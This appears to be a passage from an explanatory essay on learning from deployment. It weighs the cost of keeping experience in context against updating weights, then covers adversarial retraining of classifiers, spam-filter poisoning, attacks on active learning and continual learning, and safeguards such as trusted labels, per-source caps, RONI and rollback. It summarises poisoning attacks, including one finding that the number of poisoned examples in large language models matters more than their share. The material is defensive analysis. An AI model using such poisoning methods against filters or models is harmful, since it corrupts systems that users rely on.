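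The essay argues that storing ever more experience outside the weights does not scale, and that compressing it into the weights helps a model generalise. It adds that much of the most useful information, such as what users want and which mistakes the model tends to make, appears only in deployment. Many of these situations can't be simulated thousands of times in training, so a model has to learn from a few real cases. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said the problem may be easier than it looks.

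Early tests show that storing experience in context works but becomes expensive. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives models a series of related tasks and measures how much they improve over starting afresh each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, and did better than more elaborate memory systems. This supports context over other ways of storing experience outside the weights, but does not show that context beats well-designed weight updates.

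Bajaj (2026) ran a longer test in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, with 174 questions about one database of Formula 1 results. The benefit of keeping the history was largest late in the series, so short tests may underestimate it. But the history grew from about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 95,000, and the cost roughly doubled. Mixing different tasks in one history raises the cost further. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), running GPT-5.6 Sol on 398 items from seven tasks cost $89 when the model started afresh each time, $456 with a single shared history, and $170 with separate histories.

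Engineers can store short lessons instead of the whole history. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) reports that such a system raised the share of tasks that three models completed by 4.2 to 21.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also raised the cost of each task from $0.19 to $0.80. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that lessons need maintenance too. Rule-based expert systems, an earlier approach to AI, stored experts' knowledge as explicit rules, which became inconsistent and costly to maintain as they accumulated.

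The choice between updating a classifier's weights and putting examples in its context depends heavily on volume. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) recommends comparing the total cost of each approach over its lifetime, including labelling, computation, maintenance and failures. Suppose an update to the weights costs $5,000 and putting examples in context adds a tenth of a cent to each classification, so that the costs are equal after 5 million inputs. A fleet of cars that processes a million images a day would reach that point in five days, while a clinic that reads a hundred scans a day would take about 137 years. The clinic therefore has good reason to use context if its model can handle the images, and the fleet to update the weights, though the fleet should add the expected cost of any new errors to the $5,000.

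## Learning when opponents shape the data

Spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past filters. Supporters of online learning argue that retraining on observed attacks fixes the weaknesses those attacks exploited. Sceptics reply that opponents will find other weaknesses, or will corrupt the data so that retraining makes the classifier worse. Experiments so far mostly suggest that retraining helps against attacks like those already seen but not against unfamiliar ones.

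### Spam filters

Early statistical spam filters scored each message by how often its words had appeared in spam and in wanted mail. Users kept marking messages, which updated the counts and was supposed to help the filter keep up with spammers. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), the filter developer Jonathan Zdziarski recalls that most people in the field expected these filters to handle spammers for them. Instead, he writes, machine learning had degenerated into a "cat and mouse game" between spammers and filter authors. He proposed making more of the filter adaptive, so that it would also learn the best way to split a message into parts.

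In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that almost all learning algorithms assume the process producing the data doesn't depend on the classifier. But spammers learn to defeat a filter, so its accuracy can fall rapidly after release. According to Dalvi and colleagues, the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly.

One proposed method treats classification as a game between the classifier and its opponent. It works out the opponent's best strategy and builds the classifier that does best against that strategy.

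Suppose a filter scores messages in whole points and blocks those that score 10 or more. Spammers can disguise a message to lower its score, but each point costs them 1 cent in lost sales because the disguise makes the offer harder to read. A delivered message earns them 4.5 cents, so it pays to lower a score from 13 to 9, which costs 4 cents, but not from 14 to 9, which costs 5 cents. If there are 500 spam messages at each score from 10 to 13, 2,000 disguised messages will arrive with a score of 9.

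Before the disguises, 1,000 messages had a score of 9 and 900 of them were wanted, so the filter was right to deliver them. Disguised spam has raised the total to 3,000, of which only 30% are wanted. A filter designed around the spammers' incentives can block every message with that score from the start, but its users then lose the 900 wanted messages. The spammers can aim for a score of 8 instead, but messages that started at 13 are then no longer worth disguising.

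In tests on spam, Dalvi and colleagues' approach could greatly outperform a classifier trained in the standard way, and it adapted automatically as the opponent's manipulations changed. They add that this holds "within the parameters of the problem", which is an important limit because the classifier accounts only for the kinds of manipulation in its model of the opponent. In the example above, spammers who send their offer as a picture might avoid the costs that the model assumes.

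Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticise earlier work for unrealistically assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Real spammers have to spend time finding out what gets through. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe the longer contest, in which opponents change their strategy to avoid the current classifier and its developers then update it in response.

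### Three rounds of attack and retraining

Researchers have run this contest under controlled conditions, with language models as the classifiers and paid workers as the opponents. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The model answered "neither" to the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, although this follows from the passage.

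In each round, a worker received a passage and a target answer and wrote a statement to fit them. The worker saw the model's prediction and kept writing statements until the model got one wrong or the worker ran out of tries. At least two other people then checked each statement that fooled the model. Nie and colleagues added the round's data to the training set, trained a new model and had workers attack that one. Most of the adversarial training described earlier limits attackers to tiny changes to an existing input, but these workers could write whatever they liked.

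The share of statements that were confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third. Retraining doesn't explain the whole drop, because the researchers also switched from BERT to a stronger model, RoBERTa, after the first round. The third round, however, included new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. On its Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell further, to 6.9%.

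BERT is a better test of whether old attacks prepare a model for new ones, because it was the workers' target only in the first round. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on confirmed examples that fooled each round's target. Random guessing would get 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
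| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Adding a round's own attacks to the training data raised accuracy on that round by about 13 points in both round 2 and round 3. Adding the previous round's attacks raised it by only about 4 points. The model therefore learned mostly about the kinds of attack it had already seen. The workers also changed their approach, as statements that relied on numbers fell from 38% of sampled successful attacks in round 1 to 32% in round 2, and fell further in round 3.

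Retraining lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples by about a point at most. Nie and colleagues kept ordinary examples in the training set throughout, which probably helped.

### Twenty rounds

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested the effect of many more rounds. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used the same kind of task but only ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without seeing a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round. For the test set, researchers wrote nearly 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model to attack.

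For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the constantly updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It got 84.4% of the test right, compared with about 79% for the model trained on ordinary statements (inferred from the error reduction) and 93.2% for people.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the reversal to the variety of the data. Workers who faced an improving model had to keep finding new ways to fool it, so their statements became more complex over time, while the ordinary statements stayed much the same. Each attack also cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary example. A team that can afford only a few rounds may therefore do better to spend its money on ordinary examples.

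Even after 20 rounds, with about 700 training examples for each passage, the best model was well short of human accuracy. A real spam filter must handle far more variety than ten passages provide, so similar coverage would take much longer. The benefit also didn't extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside test sets, all three final models did about as well as the starting model.

### Whether training on attacks helps on other data

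Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment on this problem. Workers read short Wikipedia passages, wrote questions about them and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or just to write questions. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions meant to fool a model and ordinary questions about the same passages.

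Models trained on attacks, which are questions written to fool a model, usually did better on attack questions from earlier research than models trained on ordinary questions. RoBERTa's advantage was about 6 to 9 points. But on 12 outside datasets, ordinary questions were usually better training data, and BERT did significantly better with them on 9 of the 12. On biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on successful attacks. Attack data often helped on the DROP dataset, but its creators had also collected it by trying to fool a model.

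The workers' incentives help explain this. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful attacks. Training only on attacks therefore gives a new model few examples of the kinds of questions its predecessor answered well.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool a model usually made better training data than only the questions that succeeded. Adding attacks to the original training data closed the gap with ordinary questions on more datasets than training on attacks alone. Engineers who retrain a filter on reported failures should therefore mix in plenty of ordinary examples, including some that the filter already gets right.

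### A filter meant to fail very rarely

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by how long people took to find a failure. They trained the injury classifier described earlier, which screened story continuations, on handwritten attacks, automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks that people wrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements.

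This training roughly doubled the average time needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Attacks that worked on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so retraining had missed most of the remaining weaknesses rather than created them. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, and more of them involved injuries that the text only implied.

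How much this helps depends on whether an attacker can reuse a success. In 1,000 hours, people with the tool would find about 4,600 failures in the original classifier and about 2,300 in the final one, but a spammer who can send one successful message to a million people needs to find only one failure. A more skilled attacker would probably be faster than these workers, since the researchers, using different methods, found more blatant failures than the workers did.

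On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. The test was too small to show whether the true miss rate changed, because two misses are consistent with anything from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low failure rate to a very strict threshold, which rejected any continuation with a score above about 0.2%. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless text. That did little harm here because the story generator could try again, but a spam filter that threw away a quarter of wanted mail would be useless.

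The main models in these four studies had fewer than 400 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to fail much less often, but they thought developers would still face much the same problem because even the best models of the time misunderstood many things that people understand.

### Poisoned training data

In those experiments, the researchers chose what went into the training set, and other people checked at least some of the labels. A spam filter that retrains on the mail it receives has less protection. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an opponent with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical filter, useless. Spammers may not need to break into anything to get this access, because a filter learns what spam looks like from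 messages that spammers wrote.

Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a more focused attack, which stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. A business could lose a customer's order this way while the rest of its mail arrived normally. Tests of overall accuracy would probably not reveal the attack because it affects so few messages.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The public evidence that Tay learned bigotry from its users is thin, although this is the best-known story about learning from hostile users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and did not explain in detail how Tay learned from conversations. Tay made some of the offensive posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It is therefore a better example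 of a system released without adequate safeguards than of poisoned training data.

### Attacks on the choice of what to label

Active learning, where software picks the inputs that people should label, gives opponents another way to attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) studied active learning that uses features from a pretrained network, a common approach when the dataset is small. They found that an attacker could slightly alter inputs so that the software selected them almost exclusively, even when unaltered inputs vastly outnumbered them. This lowered the resulting model's test accuracy from 86% to 34%.

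Opponents' influence on the data is a serious problem for the five-step argument, because the experiment combined transfer learning with online learning. Pretrained features make useful examples easier to find, but an attacker who knows the features can influence which examples the system finds. Careful labelling may not prevent this, since reviewers can label only the examples the software shows them.

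An opponent can also do harm by wasting reviewers' time. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 10,089 inputs, of which 90 were real examples of a rare category. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen flagged inputs, they find about nine of these examples. If an opponent adds 100,000 inputs that trigger the detector, reviewers who label the same number find about one, even if every label is correct. Engineers can protect some of the reviewers' time by reserving it for randomly chosen traffic, although random samples contain very few rare cases.

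### Damage to later updates

Poisoned data can also make it harder for a model to learn new classes later. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) tested this on three continual-learning methods. They trained models on handwritten digits or small photographs one class at a time and corrupted the data for one of the updates. Accuracy on a later class fell by up to 62% for digits and up to 40% for photographs. Some attacks also made the models forget more of what they had learned before.

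Several attacks had little effect on some methods, and a few raised accuracy on the later class. The largest drops in accuracy came from attacks in which the attacker controlled all the data in one update, which would be difficult in most deployments. The researchers haven't yet tested whether corrupting a small part of an update would work as well.

The timing of the damage matters more than the exact numbers. Engineers normally test an update on the model's existing classes, but the harm may appear only when they train it on a new one. Kluss and Bunzel give the example of a cancer detector that must learn newly discovered cancers. If it learned a new type badly, its developers might blame a shortage of examples rather than an update from months before.

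### Safeguards on updates

The most direct safeguard is to train only on labels that trusted people have checked. In Nie and colleagues' first round, the checkers failed to confirm about 38% of the apparent model errors, and in the second and third rounds about half. As a model improves, a growing share of the complaints about it may be mistaken, even when nobody submits false ones on purpose. Confirmed errors were also much more useful for training. By the later rounds, models trained on unconfirmed examples did no better than chance.

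Engineers can also limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose 10,000 honest users each report 5 messages, while a spammer with 300 accounts reports 100 from each. The spammer supplies 30,000 of the 80,000 labels, or 37.5%. If engineers accept at most 5 reports from each account, the spammer's share falls to about 3%. But the attack by Nelson and colleagues needed only 1%, and the spammer can open more accounts. For large language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so adding honest data may not help much.

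A cap also excludes some of the best data on rare categories. If one clinic sees most of the patients with a rare disease, limiting its contribution removes the examples the classifier most needs. It would make more sense to verify that clinic's identity and labels, then accept everything it sends.

Another approach is to test how each new example affects the model. One of Nelson and colleagues' defences, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), leaves out messages that make the filter less accurate. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adding RONI to deal with less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Such screening is less likely to stop an attack on a particular message, because the damage may not show up in a general test. It may also reject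 genuine examples of a rare category if they look like errors.

Regression tests check a whole update before release. Engineers run the new model on a fixed set of inputs and reject it if accuracy falls on any important category. The set should include past attacks, since an update that stops new spam could let old spam through again. But no fixed set can cover every message an opponent might target, or a class that doesn't exist yet. Engineers could look for the damage Kluss and Bunzel describe by training a copy of the updated model on a held-back class and checking that it still learns normally.

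If a bad update gets through anyway, engineers can restore an earlier version if they kept the old weights and a record of which data went into each version. Suppose a filter updates every night and its developers discover poisoned data after ten days. Going back ten versions removes the damage, but it also removes ten days of legitimate corrections, so recent attacks will work again. The developers then have to find and remove the poisoned examples, or retraining will repeat the damage.

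### The cost of a slower response

Most of these safeguards take time, and a quick response is the main reason to learn from deployment in the first place. Suppose spammers switch to a new disguise at regular intervals, and each disguise works until the filter's next update. One filter retrains on user reports within an hour. The other waits 6 hours for trusted labels, 2 hours for regression tests and 24 hours for a trial on a small share of users, or 32 hours in all. If spam arrives at a steady rate, the share that gets through is:

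| Spammers change disguise | Update after 1 hour | Update after 32 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once a week | 0.6% | 19% |
| Once a day | 4% | 100% |

When the disguise changes every day, the cautious filter is always out of date, because each update arrives after the spammers have switched to a new disguise. But the quick filter trains on reports that nobody has checked, so an opponent could submit enough false reports to ruin it. The regret bounds described earlier don't settle which filter is better, because they don't protect against false labels.

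Engineers can avoid part of the delay by keeping emergency measures separate from training. If a few trusted reviewers confirm a new attack, engineers can add a temporary rule within minutes to block its exact wording or link. The rule affects few other messages and can expire after a week. Meanwhile, the examples can go through the slower checks before they are used to update the model's weights. The rule won't stop a reworded version of the attack, so the model still needs the slower update.

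The right amount of caution depends on who can influence the data. A public spam filter needs all of these safeguards, because anyone can send it messages or open an account. A clinic that trains only on its own scans, labelled by its own doctors, faces much less risk of poisoning and can omit per-source limits. It still needs regression tests and a way to restore the old model, since an update on untampered data can also make a classifier forget what it learned earlier.
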